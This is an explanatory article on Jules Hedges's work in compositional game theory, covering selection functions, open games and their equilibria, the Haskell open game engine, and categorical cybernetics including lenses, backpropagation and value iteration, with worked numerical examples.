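# Jules Hedges on open games, categorical cybernetics and safe AI

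## Early work on selection functions, to 2016

Jules Hedges is a mathematician and computer scientist at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. They helped create compositional game theory, in which a modeller assembles a large game from small parts. They later proposed categorical cybernetics, which applies the same mathematics to learning, control and inference. Since late 2023 they have written about how it could help make artificial intelligence safer. Their work began with a smaller theory about selection functions, which model how a player picks a move.

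Hedges received their doctorate in 2016 from Queen Mary University of London, where the computer scientist Paulo Oliva supervised their thesis, *Towards compositional game theory* (2016). By then they already held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Oxford. They coined the term "categorical cybernetics" in 2019 and moved to Glasgow in 2020, according to *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* (2023) by Matteo Capucci, who moved there at the same time to start a PhD. The University of Strathclyde's page *Dr Jules Hedges* lists them as a Chancellor's Fellow. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Jules Hedges*, they also co-founded the non-profit Institute for Categorical Cybernetics and 20squares, a startup that does economic modelling for blockchain projects. Much of their other work was in applied category theory, which uses a branch of abstract mathematics in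 fields such as physics, linguistics and economics. Hedges sat on the editorial board of *Compositionality*, a journal for such work, from 2017 to 2024. The field's yearly conference began in Leiden in 2018. About 120 people attended in 2019, and Hedges and the mathematician John Baez wrote up all the talks, according to Baez's *Applied Category Theory 2019 Talks* (2019). When the conference came to Strathclyde in 2022, the *Call for participation* on the Category Theory Zulip listed Hedges first among the four organisers.

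### Games, categories and diagrams

In economics, a game has players, a set of moves for each player, and a rule that turns everybody's moves into an outcome. Two supermarkets setting this week's price of milk are playing a game. A strategy specifies a player's move for everything the player might observe before choosing. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome, and it need not be money. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A game can have more than one Nash equilibrium. For example, when drivers choose a side of the road, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right.

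A category consists of objects and arrows between them, where arrows that meet end to end compose into a single arrow. For example, the objects might be ingredients, batter and cake. Mixing is an arrow from ingredients to batter, baking is an arrow from batter to cake, and mixing followed by baking is their composite. Corfield (2023) writes in *Seminar on Applied Category Theory* that the language can represent "anything that can be perceived as a process". A string diagram represents a composite of arrows exactly, using boxes and wires. The batter wire runs from the mixing box to the baking box, and a box for making icing sits alongside because neither job depends on the other.

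Physicists and linguists were already using string diagrams when *Compositionality and String Diagrams for Game Theory* (Hedges, Shprits and colleagues, 2016) applied them to games. Hedges also worked in linguistics. *A Generalised Quantifier Theory of Natural Language in Categorical Compositional Distributional Semantics* (Hedges and Sadrzadeh, 2016) builds on a model that computes a sentence's meaning from its grammar and from statistics about its words. The paper extends this model to words such as "every" and "most", and proves that one version of the construction agrees with the standard truth conditions for such words.

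These uses have compositionality in common. A theory is compositional when one can compute the behaviour of a whole from the behaviour of its parts and the way they join. Hedges's thesis gives the example of an engineer who can reason about an oil refinery from knowing how pumps and pipes behave.

### Selection functions

Suppose a player must choose from a set X, and R is the set of possible outcomes. The rules of the game and the behaviour of everybody else matter to this player only through one function p : X → R, which gives the outcome that would follow each choice. A selection function is a rule

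ε : (X → R) → X

that takes any such p and returns a choice. It is a higher-order function, meaning that its input is itself a function.

Martín Escardó, of the University of Birmingham, and Oliva developed the theory in papers from 2010 onwards. In *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, they explain it with a visit to a petrol station. X is the set of fuels on sale, and p gives the price per litre of each. The selection function is the driver's rule, "take the cheapest". When prices change, p changes and the driver may buy a different fuel, but the rule stays the same.

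Economists usually assume a different rule, argmax. For a finite set X and a function p from X to the real numbers R, argmax(p) is some x₀ in X such that p(x₀) ≥ p(x) for every x in X. Argmax takes a function from choices to numbers and returns a choice, so it has the type above. If several choices tie for best, argmax must return only one of them, which causes problems later.

The related function max returns the best value instead of the best choice, so it has type (X → R) → R. Escardó and Oliva call any function of that type a quantifier. The name comes from logic, where "there exists" takes a predicate (a function from X to true or false) and returns true or false. A selection function ε attains a quantifier φ when φ(p) = p(ε(p)) for every p. For max and argmax, this means that evaluating p at the best choice gives the best value.

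Neither definition involves numbers or maximising. If choices and outcomes are the same set, a rule that returns a fixed point of p (an x with p(x) = x) is also a selection function, provided the functions in question have fixed points. Higher-order game theory results from letting players follow any selection function.

### The product and backward induction

Player 1 chooses from X by the rule ε. Player 2 sees that choice and chooses from Y by the rule δ. The function q : X × Y → R gives the outcome. Escardó and Oliva's product ε ⊗ δ is a selection function for the pair of moves, and it works in three steps.

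1. For each possible x, find player 2's reply: b(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y)).
2. Put those replies into the outcome function, so that player 1 faces a function of x alone, and let player 1 choose: a = ε(x ↦ q(x, b(x))).
3. Return the play: (ε ⊗ δ)(q) = (a, b(a)).

This is backward induction, the standard method for games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves. One solves the last move for every possible history, substitutes the answers, and repeats the process for the move before it.

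A small market entry game illustrates it. Player 1 is a firm that can enter a market or stay out, and player 2 is the firm already there, which can fight or accommodate the newcomer. The first number in each pair is player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 enters | (−1, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Player 1 stays out | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

In the textbook version of the market entry game, player 2 moves only if player 1 has entered. The theory cannot express this directly because it requires the same players to move, with the same options, whatever happened before. Hedges mentions this game as one that the requirement rules out. In the table, player 2 therefore always chooses a reply, which has no effect if player 1 stays out.

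Each outcome is a pair of numbers. Player 1's ε maximises the first and player 2's δ maximises the second. If player 1 enters, player 2 compares −1 for fighting with 1 for accommodating, so b(enter) = accommodate. If player 1 stays out, player 2 gets 3 either way, so δ may return either reply. Player 1 compares 2 for entering with 0 for staying out, and enters. The product of ε and δ returns entry and accommodation, with payoffs (2, 1).

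The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which player 2 plans to fight any entrant and player 1 stays out. Entering would reduce player 1's payoff from 0 to −1, and player 2 gets 3 whatever they plan while player 1 stays out, so neither gains by changing alone. But the threat is empty, since once player 1 enters, fighting gives player 2 −1 instead of 1. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies form an equilibrium from every position onwards, including positions that play never reaches. Step 1 of the product finds a good reply in every position, so it excludes the empty threat.

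For any fixed number of rounds, the product of all the players' selection functions also gives the play of a subgame perfect equilibrium. Escardó and Oliva proved this and extended it to games with no fixed limit on length, provided that finitely many moves always settle the outcome. Hedges, who reproves the finite case in the thesis and credits it to them, thinks it deserves to be called the fundamental theorem of higher-order game theory. The proof works backwards from the last player. If the product already gives the right continuation after every possible move by player i, then the function passed to player i's selection function maps each move to the outcome that results when all later players follow their strategies. The move that the selection function returns is therefore rational.

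The theorem yields one equilibrium play, but a game with ties may have several. Joe Bolt, Hedges and Philipp Zahn later showed, in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018), that if each selection function returns all its good choices at once, their product does not compute the set of all subgame perfect plays. Its output corresponds to a different solution concept, related to repeatedly removing strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

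### What Hedges added

Escardó and Oliva's games were sequential, and their solution starts from the last player. Games with simultaneous moves have no last player, so they needed a different definition, which Hedges (2013) gave in *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals*. If the other players' strategies are held fixed, the outcome is a function of player i's strategy. Player i's quantifier takes this function and, in this paper, returns a set of good outcomes. The strategies form a generalised Nash equilibrium if the actual outcome is in every player's set. When every player's quantifier is max, this is the usual Nash equilibrium.

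John Nash had proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Hedges used the same kind of fixed-point argument to prove a counterpart for players with other goals. Hedges's theorem requires, among other conditions, that outcomes depend linearly on each player's randomised strategy and that each player's set of good outcomes be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. These conditions exclude many of the players that the theory was meant to cover. In the thesis three years later, Hedges still lists the question of what randomising should mean for an arbitrary higher-order player as an open problem.

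Some of those players appear in *Selection Equilibria of Higher-Order Games* (Oliva, Hedges and colleagues, 2017), which a chapter of the thesis draws on. In one example, three voters choose between candidates a and b, and the majority wins. A "Keynesian" voter cares only about having voted for the winner, like the investors in John Maynard Keynes's writing who back whatever other investors will back. This voter's selection function returns the fixed points of the function from their own vote to the winner, or both votes if there are no fixed points. A "punk" voter wants to have voted for the loser.

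If three Keynesians vote b, a, a, then a wins whatever the first voter does. The only fixed point is a, so the first voter should have voted for a. Checking every case this way leaves the two expected equilibria, all for a and all for b. Quantifiers do much worse because they test only the outcome and ignore the vote. The outcome a is the majority's choice, so b, a, a passes the test, and by the same test all eight ways of voting are equilibria. The thesis concludes that a modeller should describe players by their good moves rather than their good outcomes. This looks right if an equilibrium concept should rule out some ways of playing.

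It is less clear that such players go beyond ordinary game theory. If each voter gets a utility of 1 when their ballot matches the winner and 0 otherwise, the ordinary Nash equilibria are the same two. The selection function is mainly more convenient, because it lets the modeller keep "who won" as the outcome and make the odd goal part of the voter, where it arguably belongs.

*The selection monad as a CPS translation* (Hedges, 2015) connected the theory to programming languages. Programmers sometimes pass a continuation to a piece of code, which is a function that represents what the rest of the program will do with the result. A selection function is a computation of this kind, because it receives the function from choices to outcomes and returns the choice. In the thesis, Hedges generalizes this into the principle that one should define every piece of a game relative to an arbitrary continuation,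 and suggests that this may be the most important idea in the thesis.

### Why the theory was not yet compositional

The product resembles composition in that it takes two selection functions and returns a third, but it only joins players so that each sees all the earlier moves. Simultaneous play needs the separate definition of 2013. The product and this definition fit together badly because set-valued selection functions suit simultaneous games, while the algebra behind the product needs single-valued ones.

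The larger obstacle is the outcome function. Higher-order game theory can predict what a player will do given that player's whole environment, and it can find equilibria given all the players and one outcome function q that covers them all, but it cannot describe part of a game. Suppose one economist has modelled the entry decision above and another has modelled the price war that would follow. Each model has a gap where the other should go, but the theory has no operation for plugging the second into the first. It treats players, outcome functions and games as three different kinds of object.

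Maximising players make the difficulty worse, because two of them together do not usually behave like one larger maximiser. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by betraying the other, so both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. A theory in which a group of players can take the place of a single player must therefore allow behaviour other than maximising, which is one of Hedges's reasons for dropping utility as a starting assumption.

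Programmers build working systems from millions of lines of code, but nobody can handle game-theoretic models of comparable size. Hedges blamed this limit on the lack of composition in game theory and knew of no earlier work that had identified it as a problem. The planned uses listed in *A compositional approach to game-theoretic economic modelling*, a grant record from Britain's public research funder, UKRI, include a model of a country's energy sector built from existing models of its parts. Hedges worked out most of a solution in two weeks of February 2015, while living in Mannheim, testing definitions in the programming language Haskell before writing them down as mathematics. The result was the open game, which Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Compositional game theory* and which gives players, outcome functions and whole games a single form.

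## Open games and their equilibria, 2015 to 2023

Joining two games can create incentives that neither had alone. Two suspects who face the prisoner's dilemma once will both betray. If they expect to face it endlessly, both may stay silent, because each can punish a betrayal in later rounds, which is impossible within a single round. Ghani and colleagues call such cases emergent effects and describe the existence of a compositional theory of games as "somewhat surprising".

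Hedges turned the difficulty into a general thesis in a blog post, *On Compositionality*. Its central claim, quoted in Squishy Computer's *Compositional components, emergent protocols*, is that "the opposite of compositionality is emergent effects". If a system is more than the sum of its parts, nobody can understand it from the parts alone. Emergence therefore hinders science as well as engineering, because scientists usually explain a thing by explaining its parts. Hedges also ties compositionality to interfaces, describing it as the ability to work with an object after deliberately forgetting how it was built. Programmers do this whenever they call a sorting function without reading its code. According to Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018), a response on a programming-language weblog, Hedges considers the property "extremely delicate" but worth going to great lengths for.

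The thesis is more convincing about descriptions than about systems. If a modeller records only that both suspects betray each other, their silence in the repeated game seems inexplicable. Hedges instead recorded how each suspect would respond to any possible future consequences, which makes it possible to calculate the repeated game but requires a much fuller description of every part.

### What an open game contains

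Hedges first defined a piece of a game as something that takes an observation from a set X and produces an output in a set Y, and that part of the definition never changed. Payoffs were the difficulty until Hedges gave them their own wires, which run backwards. In *The pre-history of open games*, they describe ruling out one definition after another, going to the pub depressed when only the least likely candidate remained, and finding the next morning that it worked.

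Hedges published the definition in *String diagrams for game theory* (2015) under the name "pregames". A conference rejected the paper, mostly for being too preliminary. Neil Ghani, a computer scientist, then rewrote it with Hedges, and they released it as a preprint in March 2016. A journal's special issue also rejected that version. Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn, the economists whose discussions with Hedges had prompted the work, joined as authors for a new version. LICS, a major conference on logic in computer science, accepted it for 2018.

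An open game G : (X, S) → (Y, R) has four kinds of wire. X carries what its players may observe, and Y carries the moves they make. R brings payoffs back from whatever happens later, and S passes payoffs back to whatever came earlier. The game itself has four parts:

- a set Σ of strategy profiles, each of which fixes a strategy for every player inside G
- a play function P : Σ × X → Y, which turns a profile and an observation into a move
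- a coplay function C : Σ × X × R → S, which works out the payoff to send back
- a best response relation for each context, which specifies when one profile is a best response to another.

A context is a pair (x, k), where the history x in X is what has happened so far and the continuation k : Y → R gives the payoff that would follow each possible move. Selection functions already took a continuation as input, and open games add the history and apply the idea to groups of players. A profile is an equilibrium in a context if it is a best response to itself there. The context reduces the effect of all the other players on an open game to one value and one function. Hedges (2019), in *The game semantics of game theory*, calls it a "compressed representation" of a situation in which one could play the game.

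Coplay is the least intuitive part of an open game. Ghani and colleagues explain it with the example of a person who gives a friend money to buy champagne. The friend sees the money, goes shopping and hands back a bottle. The friend's coplay function determines what the giver gets back, and the giver considers this when deciding how much to hand over.

Three kinds of piece are enough to start building open games. A decision is a single player whose strategy is a function from X to Y and who wants the move with the highest k. A function, such as a rule or a payoff table, is an open game with one strategy, which is always an equilibrium because the game has no player who could deviate. A counit is a bent wire that turns a number computed by the rules into an earlier player's payoff. Wires cannot bend the other way because later events affect earlier players only through those players' reasoning.

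### Joining games in sequence and in parallel

Suppose H follows G. The wires between them must match, so G has type (X, S) → (Y, R) and H has type (Y, R) → (Z, Q). The composition rule takes a profile σ for G, a profile τ for H and an outside context (x, k), and it has three steps.

1. Find H's context. Its history is P_G(σ, x), the move that G makes, and its continuation is k.
2. Find G's context. Its history is x. Its continuation is k′(y) = C_H(τ, y, k(P_H(τ, y))), which means: for each move y, let H respond using τ, look up the resulting payoff, and pass it back through H.
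3. The pair (σ, τ) is an equilibrium if σ is an equilibrium in G's context and τ is an equilibrium in H's.

Each piece's context therefore depends on the other piece's strategies. New incentives enter through k′, which includes H's behaviour even though G was defined without it.

An example from Hedges and colleagues, with numbers added here, shows the calculation. Two car makers buy tyres at a price p and choose how many cars to produce. Cars sell at 12 minus the total number produced. At equilibrium, each firm makes (12 − p)/3 cars. An economist can build and solve this model with p as a fixed cost, then put a tyre monopolist in front of it. The monopolist's model represents the two competing firms as an ordinary payoff function, called the continuation. Here it is p × 2(12 − p)/3, the price times the number of tyres sold (one per car, for simplicity). It is highest at p = 6, where each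 car maker produces 2 cars and the monopolist earns 24. The economist can also let one car maker move first by rewiring the diagram, without changing the profit formulas.

Parallel composition puts two games side by side so that neither observes the other. The first game's continuation, k₁(y₁), is the first component of k(y₁, P₂(σ₂, x₂)), so the second game's move stays fixed while the first game's move y₁ varies. The second game's continuation is defined symmetrically. For two decisions, the resulting equilibrium condition is exactly the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

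Ghani and colleagues state theorems that open games form a category with both kinds of composition, and that decisions joined in these ways have the usual Nash equilibria. The equilibrium result covers games with simultaneous moves and games in which players take turns and see all earlier moves. Composition is associative only if two games count as equal whenever their strategies match one to one, with the same play, coplay and best responses. Under this definition, the prisoner's dilemma equals a game in which one person picks the largest of four numbers. Ghani and colleagues acknowledge this oddity, and a more elaborate construction avoids it.

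Another problem is that one can cut the same string diagram into boxes in many ways, each giving a different formula. Hedges's *Coherence for lenses and open games* (2017) addressed this. According to Ghani and colleagues, its coherence theorem guarantees that all the formulas give the same open game, however one stretches or slides the diagram, as long as no wire bends in the forbidden direction. Modellers can therefore define a game by drawing it.

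### The entry game again

The market entry game from the previous section is now two decisions in sequence. Player 2 observes player 1's move, and a copy of that move also goes to the payoff table, which is unchanged and uses both players' moves.

In one strategy profile, player 1 stays out and player 2 plans to fight any entrant. Player 2's history is "stayed out", so player 2 gets 3 from either reply. Player 1's continuation already contains player 2's plan, so player 1 gets −1 for entering and 0 for staying out. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the profile is an equilibrium.

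Entry followed by accommodation passes the same test. Planning to accommodate while player 1 stays out fails, because player 1 would enter. Entry followed by a fight fails because player 2 would accommodate. That leaves two equilibria. (Strictly there are four profiles, because player 2 also needs a reply to staying out, but that reply changes nothing.)

Backward induction found only the equilibrium with entry. The results differ because step 1 of the composition rule gives player 2 only the history that player 1's strategy produces. If player 1 stays out, the rule never tests what player 2 would do after an entry, so an equilibrium can rest on an empty threat. Hedges knew this in 2015 and wrote that the definitions would extend easily to subgame perfect equilibrium. They kept Nash equilibrium because subgame perfection is not decidable in general, meaning that no program can always determine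 whether a profile has it.

Hedges, Shprits, Winschel and Zahn tried the stricter version in 2016. Their rule tests the second game after every possible move in the first. In the entry game, player 2 must then also choose well after an entry, so the threat fails.

This rule fails when a player cannot see the earlier move. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road. If a modeller draws them side by side, the parallel rule gives the two expected equilibria. Drawing the second driver after the first, with no wire carrying the first driver's choice to the second, should give the same game in a string diagram. But the stricter rule then requires the second driver's choice to be the best response to both left and right. Neither choice is, so the game has no equilibrium. The 2018 version uses the weaker rule.

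Hedges (2017) found a more flexible solution in *Morphisms of open games*. A morphism is a map from one open game to another that sends strategies to strategies and preserves best responses. It also includes lenses, pairs of functions running forwards and backwards, that translate between the two games' wires. A morphism from the trivial game, which has one strategy and no wires, picks out a strategy profile that is an equilibrium for every history that could arrive, with the continuation held fixed. The complete entry game receives no history, so the condition there is just Nash equilibrium. Player 2's piece can receive either "entered" or "stayed out", so a profile for that piece must be an equilibrium after both, which rules out the threat. The modeller decides which pieces must meet the condition.

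The same paper introduces external choice, an operation that combines two games so that their surroundings determine which one is played. With this operation, open games can represent the textbook market entry game, in which player 2 moves only after an entry. Hedges uses this game as the worked example.

### Repetition, chance and private information

Backward induction starts from a game's last move, but an endlessly repeated game has none. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (Hedges, 2018) computes approximate equilibria for such games, in which each choice comes within a small margin of the best. The method uses selection functions rather than open games. A program finds the equilibria of a single round by brute force and represents the infinite sum of payoffs as a stream of digits, computed only as far as needed. The equilibria are approximate because no program can always decide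 which of two such numbers is larger. Hedges calls the paper "experimental" because a full theoretical understanding is missing.

Its main example also needs a correction. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 per round if both stay silent and 1 if both betray, and a player who betrays a silent partner gets 3. Hedges counts each round a quarter as much as the one before and claims that a given pair of strategies sustains silence. With that weighting, permanent silence is worth 2⅔ to a player, while betraying from the start is worth 3⅓ even if the other player retaliates forever. Silence can last only if each round counts at least half as much as the previous one. In a separate paper, Ghani and three other colleagues treated repeated games within the theory of open games itself.

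The lack of randomness was a more serious problem. Matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, has no equilibrium unless players can randomise. Players in the original open games also knew everything about the game, but in a used-car sale, for example, the dealer usually knows more about the car than the buyer. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn dealt with both problems in *Bayesian open games* (2019).

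Letting the play and coplay functions return random results breaks composition. To send a payoff back through two games, the composition rule runs the first game's play function again to recover its move. This works if the function is deterministic, but a random function may return a different move the second time, so the payoff could belong to a move that was never made. Bolt and colleagues used a construction by the mathematician Mitchell Riley, in which the forward process also outputs a record of what happened, and the backward function uses that record instead of running the play function again. With D(Y) standing for the probability distributions on Y, and A for the set of possible records, the two functions become X → D(A × Y) and A × R → D(S).

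The context also changes to include a set Θ of facts that the piece cannot observe, a joint probability distribution over Θ and X, and a function from Θ × Y to distributions over payoffs. For a car buyer, Θ might be the car's true condition and X the asking price. The buyer uses the price to update their beliefs about the condition, then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. This follows the economist John Harsanyi, who in the 1960s treated private information as a chance event that players observe only in part. Bolt and colleagues show that their version captures exactly the standard Bayesian games of economics. The journal *Compositionality* accepted the paper in November 2021.

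### The open game engine

Even small open games are tedious to calculate by hand, and Hedges had used Haskell programs to check them from the beginning. These programs grew into the open game engine, a Haskell-based language for writing games. A modeller writes each block with lines for inputs, outputs, returns and feedback, which correspond to X, Y, R and S, and can nest blocks inside larger ones. The modeller also supplies the strategies, and the engine reports whether any player would gain by changing theirs. It does not normally search for good strategies. One of its developers calls it "fundamentally designed as an equilibrium checker" in *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), from the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics (CyberCat Institute), which Hedges co-founded. The 2025 project adapted the engine so that simulated firms could learn how to set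 prices.

20squares uses this approach to study incentives in blockchain protocols. The CyberCat Institute (2024) reposted a tutorial from the 20squares blog on building a simple version of the engine. In *Compositional game theory towards incentives modelling at scale*, Hedges lists the analysis of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) and the theory of institution design among the uses so far. *Composing games into complex institutions*, published in *PLoS ONE* in 2023, is about institution design.

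The best documented example is in CyberCat Institute's *A software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022). It concerns Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants take turns adding blocks of transactions to a shared record. In the simplified model, a proposer may add a block, and two validators vote on which block is the rightful end of the chain. Each is paid if, in the next round, their choice lies on the path with the most votes. In the engine's analysis, nobody gains by deviating from the protocol if everyone else follows it honestly.

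The developers then supposed that the previous round's proposer had held back a block and released it late. The validators see two rival blocks with no votes, one honest and one from the attacker. It is an equilibrium for both validators to vote for the honest block, but also for both to vote for the attacker's. Breaking the tie at random is not an equilibrium, because the validators may disagree and lose their rewards. The validators mainly need to agree, and the rewards do not favour the honest block.

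This finding shows clearly why the protocol is vulnerable, but researchers had already described the attack on an earlier version of Ethereum's protocol, and Barnabé Monnot had pointed it out to the developers. The model also leaves out the attacker's decision to hold back a block, so it does not show whether doing so would benefit the attacker. Open games represent time only through the order of moves and what each player sees, so the developers inserted the late block by hand and studied how the validators responded. They acknowledge that players who choose when to act are hard to model in the engine, and say the same is true of traditional game trees.

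### How far it scales

Hedges describes compositional game theory as "inherently scalable" and traditional game models as unsuitable for anything larger than toy problems. The claim is plausible for building models. In the Ethereum example, changing how validators are paid requires editing one block of the model, and the rest still works as long as that block's inputs and outputs stay the same. But the example has only three players making decisions, whereas in 2016 Hedges and colleagues were aiming for the economic equivalent of tens of millions of lines of code.

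Finding an equilibrium of a large model is much harder than checking one. Suppose ten players can each face ten situations, with two possible actions in each. Every player has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strategies, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ profiles, or about 10³⁰. Checking one profile is easy, because each player only has to compare two actions in the situation that arises, but there are far too many profiles to try them all. A checker is therefore useful to a modeller who already has a good guess, such as "everyone follows the protocol", but it is not enough to predict what will happen in an unfamiliar market.

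Ghani and colleagues cite results showing that even approximate equilibria are hard to compute in general, but point out that these results usually concern games described as a single block. They hope that algorithms can exploit the way a game is put together, and leave this to future work. This might help with many practical models, but it cannot remove the worst cases, because every ordinary finite game can also be written as an open game.

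Outside the group, *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) includes a summary of open games in its survey of the field. This suggests interest in the mathematics, but is little evidence of whether economists find it useful. The engine's own developers carried out both the Ethereum and pricing projects. Hedges names ease of use as the biggest obstacle. They want specialists with moderate programming experience to build such models in their daily work, but concede that the tools are "still too intimidating" for these specialists.

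## Categorical cybernetics, 2018 to 2026

For about a year and a half, Hedges worked with the play and coplay functions of open games without knowing that computer scientists already called such pairs lenses. While tidying up the mathematics at Oxford, they separated these functions from the parts of the definition that concern strategy, and presented them at a seminar. Jeremy Gibbons, a computer scientist in the audience, commented that the functions looked like lenses. He was right, though Hedges had thought lenses were a programming tool with no bearing on games. Hedges recounts this in a blog post, *Lenses for philosophers* (2018).

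In the definition that Hedges gave in *Coherence for lenses and open games*, a lens from (X, S) to (Y, R) consists of two functions:

- a view function v : X → Y, which runs forwards
- an update function u : X × R → S, which runs backwards and can also use the original input.

In a database, X might contain customer records and Y might contain their addresses. The view function reads the address from a record. The update function takes the old record and a new address, and returns the updated record. In an open game with a fixed strategy, the view function is play and the update function is coplay.

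To compose two lenses, one runs both view functions forwards and then both update functions backwards:

v(x) = v₂(v₁(x))

u(x, q) = u₁(x, u₂(v₁(x), q))

Hedges counts at least nine independent discoveries of this structure. The earliest they know of is by the logician Kurt Gödel, who lectured on it in 1941 and published it in 1958 as part of a method for translating proofs. In Gödel's method, a proof that A implies B has a forward part, which turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a backward part, which turns any attempt to refute B into an attempt to refute A. These proofs combine exactly as lenses do. The name "lens" dates from a 2005 computer science paper on converting data in both directions.

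Database researchers usually also require lenses to obey laws. For example, reading an address just after changing it should give the new address. Hedges's lenses have no such laws, which would not make sense because a payoff is a different type of thing from a move. They are still called lenses because they compose by the same rule. Without the laws, being a lens is a weak condition, so two processes can both be lenses and have little else in common.

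### Backpropagation and optics

In late 2017 Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras released *Backprop as Functor*, a paper on how neural networks learn. Hedges saw that they had reinvented much of the category of open games. When Spivak gave a seminar on the paper in Oxford, Hedges commented that it looked like lenses. The next day he and Spivak proved that the paper's learners fit inside open games.

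To train a network, a program calculates how the final error depends on each earlier quantity. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the error. Any differentiable function f gives a lens whose view function is f and whose update function is u(x, r) = f′(x) × r, where f′ is the derivative of f and r measures how strongly the error depends on f's output.

Suppose y = 3x and the error is z = y². At x = 2, the forward pass gives y = 6 and z = 36. The backward pass starts from 1. The squaring step multiplies this by 2y and returns 12, and the tripling step multiplies that by 3 and returns 36, which is the derivative of 9x² at x = 2. Composing these lenses is the same calculation as applying the chain rule.

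Lenses are not general enough for random processes, so Bolt and colleagues had the forward process of a game leave a record for the backward one. The general version, an optic from (X, S) to (Y, R), consists of a set M of possible records, a forward process X → M × Y and a backward process M × R → S. Two optics count as equal if they differ only in whether some processing of the record happens in the forward or the backward process. With ordinary functions, the record can be the whole input, and the optic reduces to a lens.

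### The manifesto and the controller

In a 2019 blog post, *Categorical cybernetics: a manifesto*, Hedges proposed a research field based on these similarities. Cybernetics began in the 1940s as the study of feedback in machines and living things. Hedges defined it as "the control theory of complex systems", and repeats the definition in a later update, the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?*. In the update, Hedges concedes that the original movement overclaimed in the 1960s and 1970s and that the word "cybernetics" has had a bad name in universities for decades.

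The update's agenda is to treat control, learning and strategy with the same mathematics. Hedges expects three benefits from category theory: models that compose by default, models similar enough to programs that they are already partly implemented, and a disciplined way to connect models from different fields. In practice, Hedges narrows the subject to two-way processes that resemble open games. Examples in the abstract of the Bayes Centre talk *Introduction to categorical cybernetics* (2023) include derivatives, payoffs in games, values in control theory, Bayesian inference and updates to data.

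A plain lens cannot describe training, because it sends corrections only to the network's input. Applied to an image classifier, it would alter the picture until the network classified it as a cat. Training alters the network instead. Hedges and three colleagues at Strathclyde dealt with this by adding a controller. In the simplest case, the parametrised lens of Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics*, has these two functions:

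- forwards, P × X → Y
- backwards, P × X × R → Q × S

The controller supplies a parameter from P and receives feedback in Q. If the multiplier 3 in the example above becomes an adjustable parameter p, then y = px. When 12 comes back from the squaring step, the input still receives 3 × 12 = 36, and the parameter receives x × 12 = 24. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this 24 from the parameter. With a step size of 0.01, p falls from 3 to 2.76 and the error falls from 36 to about 30.5. Gradient descent is itself a lens that attaches to the parameter's wires.

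The paper's larger example is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. Both receive the same training signal, but one uses it for gradient descent and the other for gradient ascent. The second network appears twice in the diagram, once for real images and once for fakes. Another lens copies that network's parameters to both boxes in the forward pass and adds up the two corrections in the backward pass, so that both boxes represent the same network.

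In games, the parameters are strategies and the controllers are players. Capucci and colleagues describe each player by a selection relation, a selection function that may accept several choices. The Nash product combines two players by applying the usual equilibrium test to both.

This version separates a decision from the person who makes it, which the original open games did not do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two maximising players both betray. Suppose instead that one player makes both decisions and receives the sum of the payoffs. With the payoffs from the previous section, and 0 for a silent suspect whose partner betrays, the total is 4 if both suspects stay silent, 2 if both betray and 3 if only one does, so this player chooses silence twice. The game stays the same, and only the wiring to the players changes. A later post from the CyberCat Institute describes open games as "just parametrised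 lenses weighted by selection functions". Strictly, every such system determines an open game, but not every open game comes from one. A companion paper, *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021), applied the new version to game trees.

The foundations were incomplete. To define parallel composition, Capucci and colleagues assumed that the order of combining parameters does not matter, which is rarely exactly true. They believed that a more elaborate structure would handle the general case, but three years later Hedges still listed this as unproved.

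Selection relations also evaluate strategies from outside the game, since nothing in the lenses determines whether players should change strategy. Capucci moved this evaluation inside the game in *Diegetic representation of feedback in open games* (2022), whose title borrows a film term for sound that the characters can hear. Information about what other strategies would have earned travels back to the players, much as errors travel back through a neural network. The Nash equilibria are the strategies that players leave unchanged after receiving this information.

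### Planning and reinforcement learning

A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated choice. At each step a decision-maker observes the current state x and takes an action a, which yields a payoff U(x, a) and leads to a new state f(x, a). A policy π assigns an action to each state. A value function V estimates the total future payoff from each state, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 makes later payoffs count for less.

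For a fixed policy, Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022), in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition*, turn one step of the process into an optic. Its forward pass goes from the current state to the next. Its backward pass takes an estimate r of everything that follows and returns U(x, π(x)) + βr. Composing this optic with an old value function gives a better one:

V′(x) = U(x, π(x)) + βV(f(x, π(x)))

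Value iteration alternates this update with choosing the best action under the current estimates. For example, let β = 0.9. In state A, one can stay and receive 1, or move to state B and receive nothing. In state B, one receives 2 at every step forever. All estimates start at zero.

| Step | Stay in A | Move to B | New value of A | New value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 1 | 2 |
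| 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 | 0 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 | 3.42 | 5.42 |

Moving becomes the better choice at the third step, once the estimate for B has grown enough. The values approach 18 for A and 20 for B, whereas staying in A forever is worth 10.

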